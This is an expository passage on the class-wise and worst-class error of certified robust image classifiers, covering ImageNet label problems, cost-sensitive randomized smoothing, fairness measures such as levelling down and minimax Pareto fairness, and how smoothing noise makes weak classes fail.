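Kisel and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, on the training images of laptops and notebooks. It labelled 35.8% of the "laptop" images "laptop" and 44.6% "notebook". It labelled 65.8% of the "notebook" images "notebook" and 17.2% "laptop". Its error rates by the official labels were 64.2% and 34.2%, which add up to 98.4%. Counting either label as correct lowers the error rates to 19.6% and 17.0%.

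Mistaken labels can have an even larger effect than duplicate ones. Kisel and colleagues had an expert check the validation images of the class "black-footed ferret" and found that only one showed that species, while most showed domestic ferrets. A classifier that used the label only for actual black-footed ferrets would have an error of about 98% in this class, and its worst-class error on ImageNet would be at least as high.

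In a test set with 1,000 equally common classes, two classes with an error of 50% each add only 0.1 points to the average error. But they keep the worst-class error at 50% or more, so any other class can get worse, up to an error of 50%, without changing that figure. This objection is much weaker for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes have clearly different meanings.

### Error relative to what is achievable

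The simplest remedy is to merge the duplicates. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, accept either label as correct for about a dozen pairs of ImageNet classes. Besides the pairs above, these include "cassette player" and "tape player", "Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky", and "bookstore" and "library". The last pair is a judgement call, since a cash register in the image can show which of the two it is.

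Lists of mergers differ a good deal. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) proposes 42, including merging "wing" into the class for airplanes and "green lizard" into "chameleon". With enough mergers, a researcher could make almost any weak class disappear. Researchers who use worst-class error on ImageNet should therefore choose the list before seeing the results.

A more general reply is to subtract the unavoidable error. In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) define a model's regret on a data source as its expected loss minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves on that source. They recommend choosing the model whose largest regret across all possible sources is smallest.

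A simple estimation problem illustrates the difference. The task is to guess the mean of some data, and the loss is the squared distance between the guess and each data point. One source always produces 0.1. The other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The only permitted guesses are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Guess | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the noisy source | Largest loss | Largest regret |
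|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The guess 0.6 is better when judged by the largest loss, although it is far from the mean of the constant source. This comparison depends on the noisy source, where 0.25 of the loss is noise that no guess could remove. Regret removes most of the noise, and 0.3 is better by that measure. The sunglasses case is closely similar because an unavoidable error also hides the avoidable ones there.

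Regret does not carry over directly to single classes, because the lowest achievable error on class k is always zero. A classifier that always answers k makes no mistakes on that class. Each class's regret therefore equals its error, and the largest regret is the worst-class error. Agarwal and Zhang give an example in which regret goes wrong for a similar reason. One model has no loss on the first source and the maximum loss of 1 on the second. This useless model is the benchmark for the first source, so the regret rule picks a model with a loss of 0.9 on the second source over one with a loss of 0.4. They consider the ordinary worst-case choice arguably the right one there.

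A useful standard for classes must consist of errors that a single classifier can achieve on all classes at once. It could be 50% for each label in the sunglasses pair and perhaps 5% for an ordinary class. Two classifiers might both have 50% error on each sunglasses label, while one has 5% error on every other class and the other has 45% on ambulances. Both have a worst-class error of 50%, but the largest excess over the standard is zero for the first and 40 percentage points for the second, which shows its failure on ambulances.

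This standard is partly a matter of choice. A classifier that always answers "sunglasses" has 0% error on one label and 100% on the other, and the two errors add up to no more than they would with an even split. For most classes, nobody knows the lowest achievable error. Researchers could use the best existing classifier as the standard, but then a weakness shared by all existing classifiers would not count as a failure.

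With certified error, the standard also depends on the radius. If two images from different classes are less than 2r apart, no classifier can label both correctly with a certified radius of r, because the point halfway between them would need two labels. Natural images are seldom that close. If two CIFAR-10 images differ by a tenth of the full range in each of their 3,072 pixel values, they are about 5.5 apart in the ℓ2 norm, well above the limit of 2 for a radius of 1. The distance between images is therefore unlikely to explain a certified error of 62% in one CIFAR-10 class. Most of that error would still count as regret relative to the lowest error that the distances between images allow.

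## The case for weighting errors by cost and the case for equal error

Average accuracy and worst-class error both count every wrong label as equally bad. A car may still brake if it mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, but it may not if it mistakes the pedestrian for a signpost. Some researchers therefore weight each mistake by the harm it does. Others want every class to have the same protection, so they judge a classifier by how far apart its class errors are.

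### Cost matrices

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, brought costs into certified robustness. One of their examples is malware detection, where labelling a malicious program harmless is worse than the reverse. They enter such harms in a cost matrix C, in which Cₖⱼ is the cost of giving an input of class k the label j. Correct labels cost nothing. For plain errors, the expected cost per input is

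Σₖ πₖ Σⱼ Cₖⱼ P( f(x) = j | y = k )

If every mistake has a cost of 1, the cost-weighted error is the average error. The certified version is stricter because an image of class k adds the cost Cₖⱼ unless there is a proof that no permitted change makes the classifier label it j.

Zhang and Evans argue that training for overall robustness uses much of a network's capacity on unimportant mistakes. They tested this on small networks, using a method that bounds the network's output over all permitted changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method could not rule out the label 9 for 10.08% of the fours when the network was trained for overall robustness. When they trained a network with a cost on that mistake alone, the figure fell to 1.02%. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 steps per pixel value, a cost on all mistakes about dogs reduced the share of dogs without a certificate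 from 57.2% to 28.9%. The average error on unaltered images did not rise in either case.

### The cost-sensitive certified radius

*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to larger networks. The ordinary certified radius, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), compares the probability p of the top label with the probability q of the runner-up. In the paper's "groupwise" radius, q is instead the highest probability among the labels with a nonzero cost, so within that radius the label can change only to a harmless one. A "pairwise" radius uses the probability of one particular wrong label and rules out only that label.

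Suppose the base classifier labels 60% of the noisy copies of a cat picture "cat", 30% "dog" and 2% "truck", with σ = 0.5. Leaving sampling error aside, the ordinary radius is 0.19. If "truck" is the only harmful mistake, the cost-sensitive radius is 0.58. If "dog" is harmful too, it is 0.19 again. The cost-sensitive radius is therefore larger than the ordinary one only when the runner-up label is harmless.

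In practice the probabilities are estimated from samples, and the usual shortcut q = 1 − p sometimes gives a better limit than separate estimates for each costly label. Xin and colleagues calculate both and keep the larger radius. For cats on CIFAR-10, with ordinary noise training, the shortcut was better for 0.9% of images when one label was costly and for 22.1% when all nine were. Each limit alone fails in at most a share α of cases, but the larger of the two can fail in up to 1.5α, which hardly matters if α is 0.1%.

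A cost-sensitive guarantee is harder to use at run time than an ordinary one, because which labels are costly depends on the true class, which the user doesn't know. The user can conclude only that if the predicted label is correct, no small change to the input will change it to a costly one.

### Training for costly mistakes

A network can't learn directly from a count of votes, because small changes to its weights usually leave the count as it was. Xin and colleagues therefore estimate the radius from the network's average predicted probabilities, and add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

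penalty = max(γ − radius, 0), for images with a radius between 0 and γ

For costly mistakes, the training method multiplies the penalty by the corresponding entry in the cost matrix and uses a higher threshold γ. On CIFAR-10, γ was 16 for cats, the costly class, and 4 for the other classes, so training kept enlarging the radii of cats after it had stopped enlarging those of the other classes.

The table compares their method with the best of four training methods that ignore costs. Robustness here is the share of images in the costly class that the model labels correctly with a cost-sensitive radius above 0.5. Overall accuracy is in brackets.

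| Dataset and costly mistakes | Best method that ignores costs | Xin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cats given any wrong label | 27.3% (65.9%) | 54.8% (67.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, cats labelled "dog" | 58.0% (65.7%) | 92.4% (67.3%) |
| Imagenette (ten easy ImageNet classes), gas pumps given any wrong label | 64.6% (80.3%) | 81.1% (79.6%) |
| ImageNet, street signs given any wrong label | 70.0% (57.1%) | 84.0% (53.4%) |

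Much of the gain for cats seems to come from simply giving them more weight. Adversarial training with that extra weight reached 53.5%, nearly as much as the new method, although it reached only 80.4% when the costly mistake was "dog". On ImageNet, which has only 50 validation images of street signs, the gain amounts to seven images, and overall accuracy fell by 3.7 points. The accuracy figures also count any correct label with a radius above zero, so they don't show how many images in the other classes lost their certificates at radius 0.5.

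Xin and colleagues also report a total "robust cost", which is harder to interpret and less reliable as evidence than the shares of protected images. An image that is unprotected against three costly labels adds all three costs to the total, although an attacker can produce only one label at a time. In the test with cats and dogs, the reported totals also don't match the definition. If 50.4% of the cats are protected against a mistake that costs 1, the cost should be about 0.50 per cat, but the table gives 0.18.

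Their most realistic test used HAM10k, a set of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, with a cost of 10 for calling a malignant lesion benign and 1 for the reverse. The best method that ignored costs found 25.0% of the malignant lesions, and theirs found 41.3%. The share of malignant lesions certified at radius 0.5 rose from 21.1% to 34.4%. Even without an attack, their method still mislabeled more than half of the malignant lesions. Overall accuracy was about 83% for both methods, but it is almost useless as a measure here. The reported figures imply that about 17% of the test images were malignant, so a program that always answered "benign" would have been equally accurate.

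### When costs and worst-class error disagree

Training that lowers a classifier's cost-weighted error can raise its worst-class error. Xin and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with costs only for mistakes on cats, with one trained by MACER, a method that enlarges certified radii without regard to class. On unaltered images, the error on cats fell from 40.1% to 11.1%. The share of dogs labelled "cat" rose from 13.6% to 44.3%, while other mistakes on dogs fell from 17.4% to 9.2%, so the total error on dogs rose from 31.0% to 53.5%. If cats were the worst class before, as they often are on CIFAR-10, the worst-class error rose from 40.1% to at least 53.5%. The average error fell, so this increase would not be visible from the average alone. Xin and colleagues consider the result acceptable under a cost matrix that gives mistakes on dogs no weight, and suggest more balanced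 training as future work.

The ranking can also depend on the costs themselves. Suppose 10% of lesions are malignant and a clinic has to choose between two classifiers.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on malignant lesions | 5% | 25% |
| Error on benign lesions | 40% | 25% |
| Worst-class error | 40% | 25% |
| Cost per 100 patients if a missed malignant lesion costs 10 false alarms | 41 | 47.5 |
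| Cost per 100 patients if a missed malignant lesion costs 5 false alarms | 38.5 | 35 |

B has the lower worst-class error, but A has the lower weighted error if a missed malignant lesion counts for more than 6.75 false alarms. Most doctors would probably put the ratio well above that. Worst-class error is the wrong measure for this clinic because it gives an unnecessary examination the same weight as a missed cancer.

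### Who sets the costs

The researchers chose the 10:1 ratio in the skin experiment themselves. Zhang and Evans concede that MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no obvious cost matrices, and they design the matrices they use to represent different kinds of task. In one, loosely based on a forger who alters the amount on a cheque, the cost of changing a digit is the square of the difference between the old and new digits.

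They define cost as "potential harm to model deployer". The deployer's loss may differ greatly from that of the person the mistake injures. A car company that pays little compensation for an accident would enter a low cost for missing pedestrians, and certified training would then give pedestrians little protection. The people at risk, or a regulator acting for them, would enter a different cost.

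A full cost matrix also has many entries, 90 for ten classes and 999,000 for ImageNet. Xin and colleagues expect that people will have firm views on only a few mistakes and leave the other costs at zero. That makes the calculation easier, but the experiment with cats and dogs shows what can happen to a class whose costs are zero.

Reporting average error is also a choice about how much each mistake matters, because it gives every mistake the same weight. Worst-class error doesn't require choosing weights for the classes. As with class mixes, it is the highest average error that any division of weight among the classes can produce, so people who disagree about which classes matter can still agree on a limit. But it counts all wrong labels within a class equally, so mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist counts the same as mistaking one for a signpost.

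### Equal protection

In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) start from equality instead of harm. In their view, an attacker should have no reason to prefer one part of a dataset to another. They call it "robustness bias" when one part lies significantly closer than the rest to the decision boundary, where the label changes. The parts can be classes such as "cat", or groups of people defined by race or gender.

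They illustrate this with two classifiers that both label every point correctly. In the first, 70% of the points in one subgroup and 30% in the other are close enough to the boundary for an attack to succeed, compared with 30% in both subgroups in the second. But the second classifier also has the lower worst-subgroup error under attack, so the example supports judging classifiers by worst-subgroup error just as well as by equality of error.

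Their formula compares only correctly labelled inputs. A class in which the classifier gets 90% of the images wrong would pass if the remaining 10% were as far from the boundary as correct images elsewhere. For class errors, two simpler measures avoid this problem:

gap = maxₖ eₖ − minₖ eₖ

standard deviation = √( (1/K) Σₖ (eₖ − ē)² ), where ē is the mean of the class errors

With three classes and errors of 5%, 5% and 60%, the gap between the best and worst classes is 55 points and the standard deviation is about 26. Errors of 5%, 60% and 60% give the same two figures, although twice as many classes have 60% error.

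The gap is useful in practice because it limits how far a change in the class mix can move the average error. But an average error that stays the same under every mix may still be high.

### Levelling down

Raising the error of the two strong classes in this example from 5% to 60% would make them equal to the weak one. The gap, the standard deviation and Gini-type indices of inequality would all drop to zero. The weak class would be no better off, and if the classes are equally common, the average error would rise from 23.3% to 60%. The owner of a certified classifier could do this without retraining, by withholding a random 58% of the certificates for the two strong labels, which would cut certified accuracy in those classes from 95% to 40%.

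Philosophers call this levelling down, and use it as an objection to theories that value only equality. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply the objection to software that makes decisions about people. They imagine a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developers can flag more borderline Black patients as high risk, but this causes more false alarms, which may become too many before the gap closes. The developers could then close the gap by flagging fewer white patients, but the program would miss more cancers among them without finding any more among Black patients.

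Measures of equality can be met by making the better-off group worse off, because they don't specify how well the program must perform for both groups. Two groups count as equal whether the program finds all of their cancers, half of them or none. Developers usually pick the most accurate program among those that are equal enough. Changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least, so they tend to raise the share of cancers found in one group and lower it in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran FairLearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on a standard dataset with three different measures of equality, and each time performance fell for the better-off group and rose for the other. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap by finding fewer true cases on average in every group.

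The FairLearn result alone doesn't prove that the losses were unnecessary, since some of them may have been needed to achieve the gains. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that current reports can't settle this, because the reports often give the gap without the figure for each group. They accept gaps as a warning sign, but not as a basis for choosing a model. The same rule seems right for certified classifiers, since a gap can show that a class needs attention but not whether a new classifier is an improvement.

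The philosophical alternatives they survey have rough counterparts among measures of class error.

| Position | What matters | Closest measure for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarianism | Equality alone | Gap or standard deviation |
| Pluralist egalitarianism | Equality and total welfare | Average error plus a multiple of the gap |
| Prioritarianism | Total welfare, with extra weight on gains to the worse off | Average error with extra weight on high class errors |
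| Maximin | The position of the worst off | Worst-class error |
| Sufficientarianism | A minimum for everyone | A fixed limit on each class error |

Adding the average error to the gap doesn't always prevent levelling down. In the example, levelling down raises the average error by 36.7 points and removes a gap of 55 points, so it still improves the combined score if the gap's weight is more than two thirds of the average error's weight.

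The objection doesn't apply to worst-class error, which is 60% both before and after the strong classes get worse. It improves only when the weak class's error falls. But this is a weak defence, because worst-class error doesn't count the damage to the strong classes either.

### Minimax Pareto fairness

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, break the tie with Pareto optimality, an idea from economics. One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. A classifier is Pareto optimal if no available classifier dominates it. Martinez and colleagues choose, from the Pareto optimal classifiers, the one whose worst group has the lowest expected loss. They call the Pareto condition "no unnecessary harm". Applied to classes, it rules out errors of 60%, 60% and 60% whenever 5%, 5% and 60% are available.

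*Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) proves that a classifier with the same error in every class has the lowest possible worst-class error, provided no other classifier improves every class at once. If the equal-error classifier had error c in every class and another classifier had a worst-class error below c, all of the other classifier's errors would be below c. It would then improve every class, which contradicts the condition.

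When equal error does require waste, no class benefits from the equality. Let M be the lowest worst-class error any classifier can reach. A classifier with equal errors has an error of at least M in every class, while the minimax Pareto classifier has an error of at most M in every class. Martinez and colleagues note that a policymaker who insists on equality can start from their minimax Pareto classifier and worsen its results for the stronger groups, but they leave that decision to the policymaker.

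With two groups, the Pareto optimal classifier with the smallest gap also has the lowest worst-group loss. This is not always true with three or more. Suppose only two classifiers are available, one with class errors of 10%, 35% and 40%, and the other with class errors of 25%, 25% and 45%. Both are Pareto optimal. The second has the smaller gap, 20 points rather than 30, but its worst-class error is 5 points higher.

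The minimax rule is also similar to cost weighting. Martinez and colleagues show that, for a flexible enough set of models and losses such as cross-entropy, the usual training loss, every Pareto optimal classifier minimizes some weighted sum of the group losses. Choosing the lowest worst-group loss therefore amounts to choosing a set of weights, but the weights depend on how hard each group is to classify, not on how much harm errors on that group do. This result doesn't directly apply to counts of mistakes or missing certificates, because they are not convex losses.

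### Classes of objects and groups of people

The arguments for equality between people mostly don't apply to object classes such as trucks and frogs. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss stigma, social solidarity and whether a system shows equal concern for everyone it affects, none of which applies to a truck. Errors on objects matter because of their effects on people, so equality between object classes has little value in itself.

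Errors on some classes, such as "pedestrian" and "malignant lesion", harm people, and those people have a claim to protection that doesn't apply to classes such as "frog". But equal error across classes would not guarantee these people equal treatment. If a system misses 10% of adult pedestrians and 60% of children, and a fifth of pedestrians are children, its error on the pedestrian class is 20%. If its error on every other class is also 20%, the gap between classes is zero. Finding the difference between adults and children requires data on groups within the class.

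Classes also compete with one another more directly than groups of people do. A picture near the boundary between "cat" and "dog" can get only one of the two labels, so a change that helps cats will often hurt dogs. In the experiment of Xin and colleagues, dogs lost 22.5 points and cats gained 29. Whether that trade-off was worth making depends on the costs of the errors. It is not levelling down in the sense of Mittelstadt and colleagues, which requires a loss that brings no gain to anyone else.

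They propose "minimum rate constraints" instead of equality, which require every group to reach a certain level of performance. The equivalent for classes is an upper limit on each class's error, with average error as low as possible within those limits. The limits can differ, for example 5% for pedestrians and 30% for trucks, so a regulator can protect the people most at risk without assigning a weight to every possible mistake.

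## Does smoothing itself make one class fail?

Whether a classifier can keep every class's error below a set limit depends partly on why some classes have high error. If smoothing causes the errors, a different kind of certificate could avoid them, but if a class such as cats is hard to recognize, it will probably have high error under every method. A one-dimensional example shows that smoothing alone can make a classifier stop predicting a class entirely. It is much harder to tell how much of the imbalance on real images comes from smoothing, because some classes are also harder to recognize than others.

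### A class that disappears

Suppose each input is a single number. Numbers from −1 to 1 belong to an inner class and all other numbers to an outer class, and the base classifier labels every number correctly. Now smooth this classifier with noise σ. At 0, the center of the interval, the share of noisy copies that stay inside the interval is

p = 2Φ(1/σ) − 1

If p is above one half, the center keeps its correct label, with a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). If p is below one half, the outer class wins the vote, with a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(1 − p). The table does not account for sampling error.

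| Smoothing noise σ | Votes for the inner class at the center | Label at the center | Certified radius at the center | Share of the interval with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.4% | inner | 0.85 | almost 100% |
| 1.0 | 68.3% | inner | 0.48 | 93% |
| 1.4 | 52.5% | inner | 0.09 | 48% |
| 1.5 | 49.5% | outer | 0.02 | 0% |
| 3.0 | 26.1% | outer | 1.92 | 0% |

The distance from the center to the outer class is 1. At σ = 0.5 the certificate covers most of that distance, and at σ = 1 less than half of it. Once σ exceeds 1/Φ⁻¹(3/4), which is about 1.48, the smoothed classifier no longer predicts the inner class anywhere. The change is abrupt, since nearly half of the interval still has the correct label at σ = 1.4.

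Smoothing shrinks the inner class's region at any noise level because the outer class lies on both sides of it. With only one boundary, half of the noisy copies of a boundary point would fall on each side, and smoothing would not move the boundary. At the edge of an interval, noise can also carry a copy past the opposite edge, so the inner class gets slightly less than half of the votes there and the edge moves inward.

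With more than two classes, a label can win with less than half the votes. Mohapatra and colleagues show that, with c classes, an interval extending a distance R on either side of its center is certain to disappear once σ exceeds R/Φ⁻¹(1/2 + 1/(2c)), which is about 8 for ten classes and R = 1. However, the standard procedure abstains when no label has a majority, so the inner class still loses its last correct certificate at σ = 1.48.

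### Certificates for the wrong label

At σ = 3, the center of the inner class gets the outer label with 73.9% of the vote and a certified radius of about 1.9. The certificate is valid, but it guarantees the wrong label for every number in the inner class.

The outer class gets its fewest votes at the center, so every other number has a larger radius. If the inner class makes up 10% of the data, the smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 90% at radius 1.9 and a worst-class accuracy of zero. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labels nearly every number in both classes correctly, but 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above about 0.95, so its certified accuracy at radius 1.9 is zero. Someone who chose σ by average certified accuracy at radius 1.9 would therefore pick the classifier that mislabels the whole inner class.

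No classifier could protect both classes at that radius, because every inner number is within 1 of the outer class. But with smoothing, the inner class also has an error of 100% at radius 0.1, where an unsmoothed classifier would protect 90% of the interval.

### Regions in many dimensions

Mohapatra and colleagues extend the argument to inputs with many dimensions, such as images. They call the set of inputs to which a classifier gives one label that class's decision region. If a region fits inside a ball of radius R, with c classes and d dimensions, they prove that the smallest ball around it shrinks once

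σ > R√c / √(2(d − 1))

and that the region disappears altogether once

σ > R√c / √d

The number of dimensions matters because it makes the noise longer. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each coordinate, so in d dimensions its length is typically about σ√d. A noisy copy of the ball's center stays inside the ball only if the noise is shorter than R. With two classes and R = 1, the smoothed classifier stops predicting the ball's class anywhere at σ = 0.65 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.14 in fifty.

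A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.5 moves it by about 28 in the ℓ2 norm. If a class's region were a ball, it would need a radius of about 28 for more than half of the noisy copies of the image at its center to stay inside, even though no certified radius at that noise level exceeds 1.9.

Unbounded regions can shrink too. Mohapatra and colleagues study cones, which widen forever from a tip. With ten classes and the dimensions of CIFAR-10, a cone loses its tip under strong enough noise if the angle between its sides and its axis is less than 83.2°. With two classes, every cone narrower than a half-space loses its tip. The cone never disappears, but its tip retreats in proportion to σ. For a 45° cone and ten classes, their lower bound on the retreat is about 8.6σ, or 4.3 at σ = 0.5.

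If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all possible images fit inside a ball of radius √d/2. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that a class whose region stayed within that ball could have no certificates once σ exceeded about 0.71. With ten classes, it could not win even a plurality once σ exceeded about 1.58. Yet in their experiments, networks trained with noise at σ = 2.00 labelled 5.4% of the weakest class correctly, and more of every other class. The class regions of these networks must therefore extend well beyond the range of real images, into the noisy inputs on which they trained.

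The theorems show that smoothing favours regions of some shapes over others. Explaining why cats do badly would also require knowing the shape of the "cat" region in a trained network, which Mohapatra and colleagues do not measure. Even if smoothing shrinks a class's region, this affects the class's accuracy only if some of its images lie in the part that is lost.

### What training with noise changes

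The clearest evidence that smoothing can make whole classes fail in practice comes from networks trained without noise. Mohapatra and colleagues took an ordinary CIFAR-10 network whose class accuracies ranged from 78% to 96%, and smoothed it without retraining. At least eight of the ten classes then had zero accuracy at both σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50, while the best class had 72% and 98% respectively. An ordinary ImageNet network had zero accuracy on at least three quarters of its 1,000 classes at σ = 0.50.

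Smoothing must be the cause here, because the network and the test images stayed the same. But nobody would use a smoothed classifier like this. On CIFAR-10, the network seems to have assigned most of the noisy images to the same one or two classes.

Training on noisy images greatly narrows the gap between classes. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.12, the lowest and highest class accuracies were 0% and 100% without it, and 67% and 94% with it. Mohapatra and colleagues suggest that noise training expands the regions of compact classes the most, since these classes have many images close to their edges. This partly makes up for what those classes lose in the vote.

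The effects of noise training and voting do not cancel out exactly, partly because noise training penalizes the network for every noisy copy it gets wrong, while voting requires only enough correct copies to win. Noise training can also overcompensate, as Mohapatra and colleagues prove for data in which one class sits at a single point and the other is split between a nearby point and a distant one.

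A small numerical example shows how smoothing can make one class fail. Half of the data is at 0, in class A. Class B has 45% of the data at −0.1 and the remaining 5% at 0.9. Without noise, the three points are easy to tell apart. Suppose the classifier is the best possible one for copies with noise σ = 0.3. The noise is three times the distance between 0 and −0.1, so the noisy copies of those two points overlap almost completely. Class A has more data there, so the best classifier labels most of the overlap A. After smoothing, the inputs at −0.1 get the label A with about 55% of the vote. Class A has no errors, and class B has an error of 90%.

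Voting shrinks the region assigned to a class that others surround, as in the interval example, while training with noise can shrink the region of a spread-out class in favor of a compact one, as in this case. The theory therefore predicts that smoothed classifiers will tend to be uneven across classes, but not which classes will do worse.

Noise training also lowers accuracy overall. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) prove that above a noise level that depends on the training data, a network trained with noise can no longer fit some labelings of its training images that an ordinary network could fit. Their experiments with random labels suggest that most of the accuracy loss comes from noise training rather than the vote. This explains a lower average. It would also explain a gap between classes if the lost labelings were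 mainly those that separate similar classes, such as cats and dogs, but the theory treats the training set as a whole and doesn't show whether they are.

The details of noise training can affect the worst class as much as the noise level does. Mohapatra and colleagues normally used one noisy copy of each training image at a time. With σ fixed at 0.50, this gave a lowest class accuracy of 46%. Using 25 copies raised it to 52%, but with 50 copies it fell to zero, while the best class reached 87%. They take this as a sign of a deeper problem with noise training, although a training run that had gone wrong might look the same.

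### Class accuracies on CIFAR-10 as noise increases

In their main experiment, Mohapatra and colleagues used noise in both training and voting, as is usual. The table shows the lowest and highest class accuracies without an attack, and the mean certified radius of the correctly labelled images. The row without noise is the ordinary network described above. The ratio of odds is calculated from their figures. The odds for a class are the number of correctly labelled images divided by the number of wrongly labelled ones.

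| Smoothing noise σ | Lowest class accuracy | Highest class accuracy | Gap in points | Odds of the best class divided by odds of the worst | Mean radius of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 96% | 18 | 6.8 | |
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 25.6 | 6.7 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 33.8 | 6.6 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 39.5 | 6.1 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 52.0 | 10 | 1.07 |
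| 1.50 | 9.8% | 61.2% | 51.4 | 15 | 1.25 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 47.8 | 20 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 39.8 | 57 | 1.80 |

As the smoothing noise increased from σ = 0.12 to σ = 1.00, accuracy fell by 47 points for the weakest class and about 21 for the strongest. The mean radius of correct predictions tripled over the same range. In one comparison, the classifier labelled 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles correctly at σ = 0.12, but 22% of cats and 68% of ships at σ = 1.00.

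The gap in percentage points between the best and worst classes can widen even if noise makes every class harder to the same degree, because classes with accuracies near 100% have little room to differ. Comparing the odds of a correct classification accounts for this. In the ordinary network, the best class has 24 correct images for each wrong one and the worst has about 3.5, a ratio of 6.8. The ratio stays close to that up to σ = 0.50, although the gap in points more than doubles. From σ = 1.00 on, the ratio rises steeply, while the gap in points first levels off and then narrows because the strongest class is also failing.

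On this evidence, moderate noise seems to make all classes harder by about the same factor, while strong noise hurts the weakest class more than the others. But scales other than odds would also be reasonable, and the last ratio is very rough because the 1.2% in the bottom row has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Many published ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results use σ between 0.25 and 1.00, a range that includes the point where the pattern changes.

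### The same classes are weak without smoothing

Networks without smoothing also have weak classes. Benz and colleagues measured class accuracies for a range of these networks on six image collections. They compared the patterns of strong and weak classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. On CIFAR-10, every pair of network designs scored above 0.93, and on ImageNet every pair scored above 0.88. Changing the training algorithm or its settings made even less difference, with scores above 0.97. The patterns were less stable for handwritten digits, where one pair of networks scored only 0.64.

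Classes that are weak in so many different networks are probably weak because of the images themselves. Benz and colleagues suggest that a class does badly when another class looks much like it, and they note that networks often confuse cats and dogs. They trained their networks on balanced data, so a shortage of cat pictures can't explain why cats do badly.

Robust training seems to preserve this pattern. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) tested several defences against several attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that automobiles were always the most robust class and cats the least. In one count, cats were the weakest class in 13 of 17 models.

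Smoothed classifiers have much the same weak classes as adversarially trained ones. Xu and colleagues, who named the robust fairness problem, trained a smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10 and measured its error on each class at several perturbation sizes. The errors were high for cats and dogs and relatively low for cars and ships, as they were after adversarial training. This overlap with the classes that are hard anyway would be a coincidence if the shape of the regions alone determined which classes fail under smoothing. Smoothing could still make an existing weakness worse.

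Adversarial training also widens the gap between classes, though it involves no Gaussian noise and no vote. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, it raised the error on unaltered images of cats from 11.3% to 34.8%, and of cars from 1.8% to 6.1%. The error on cats rose by far more points, but both errors roughly tripled. The error on ships nearly doubled, from 3.5% to 6.4%. Much of the wider gap thus comes from a general rise in errors, which adds the most points where errors were already high.

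### Why robust training can favour the easier class

Xu and colleagues also offer a theory of why adversarial training widens the gap. They consider two equally common classes with normally distributed inputs, one more spread out and therefore harder to classify, and restrict the classifier to a flat boundary. In this setting, they prove that the classifier with the lowest average error under attack makes more mistakes than the best ordinary classifier on unaltered inputs of the harder class, and fewer on those of the easier class.

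A version in which each input is a single number shows how large the effect is. The easy class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The classifier labels every input below a cut-off "easy". The table gives the best cut-off for three different training goals.

| Training goal | Cut-off | Error, easy class | Error, hard class | Certified error at radius 1, easy class | Certified error at radius 1, hard class |
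|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest mistakes on unaltered inputs | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Fewest mistakes when an attacker can shift inputs by 1 | 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |
| Fewest mistakes on inputs with noise σ = 2 | 0.13 | 1.7% | 17.5% | 12.9% | 33.2% |

The attack pushes both classes towards the cut-off. The easy class is more tightly packed, so moving the cut-off away from it protects more of its inputs than it exposes in the hard class. Training for the best average therefore moves the cut-off this way, which lowers the average certified error from 25.3% to 23.0% but raises the worst-class certified error from 25.5% to 35.2%.

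Noise training has nearly the same effect in this example, as the last row shows. The vote adds nothing, because the classifier has only one boundary and smoothing doesn't move it. Training alone can therefore make a smoothed classifier less even across classes. A neural network can bend its boundary around a class, unlike the classifiers in the proof and this example, so the example shows only one possible cause of the gap.

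*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2022) extends the theory to larger attacks. Ma, Wang and Liu prove that, for a similar pair of classes, the variance of class accuracies under attack grows with the size of the attack used in training. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same trend. The table gives the accuracy of one of their networks, trained against attacks of different sizes, under a one-step attack that changes each pixel value by up to 16 levels.

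| Largest change per pixel value in training | Cats | Deer | Horses | Ships | Average of all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8 steps | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
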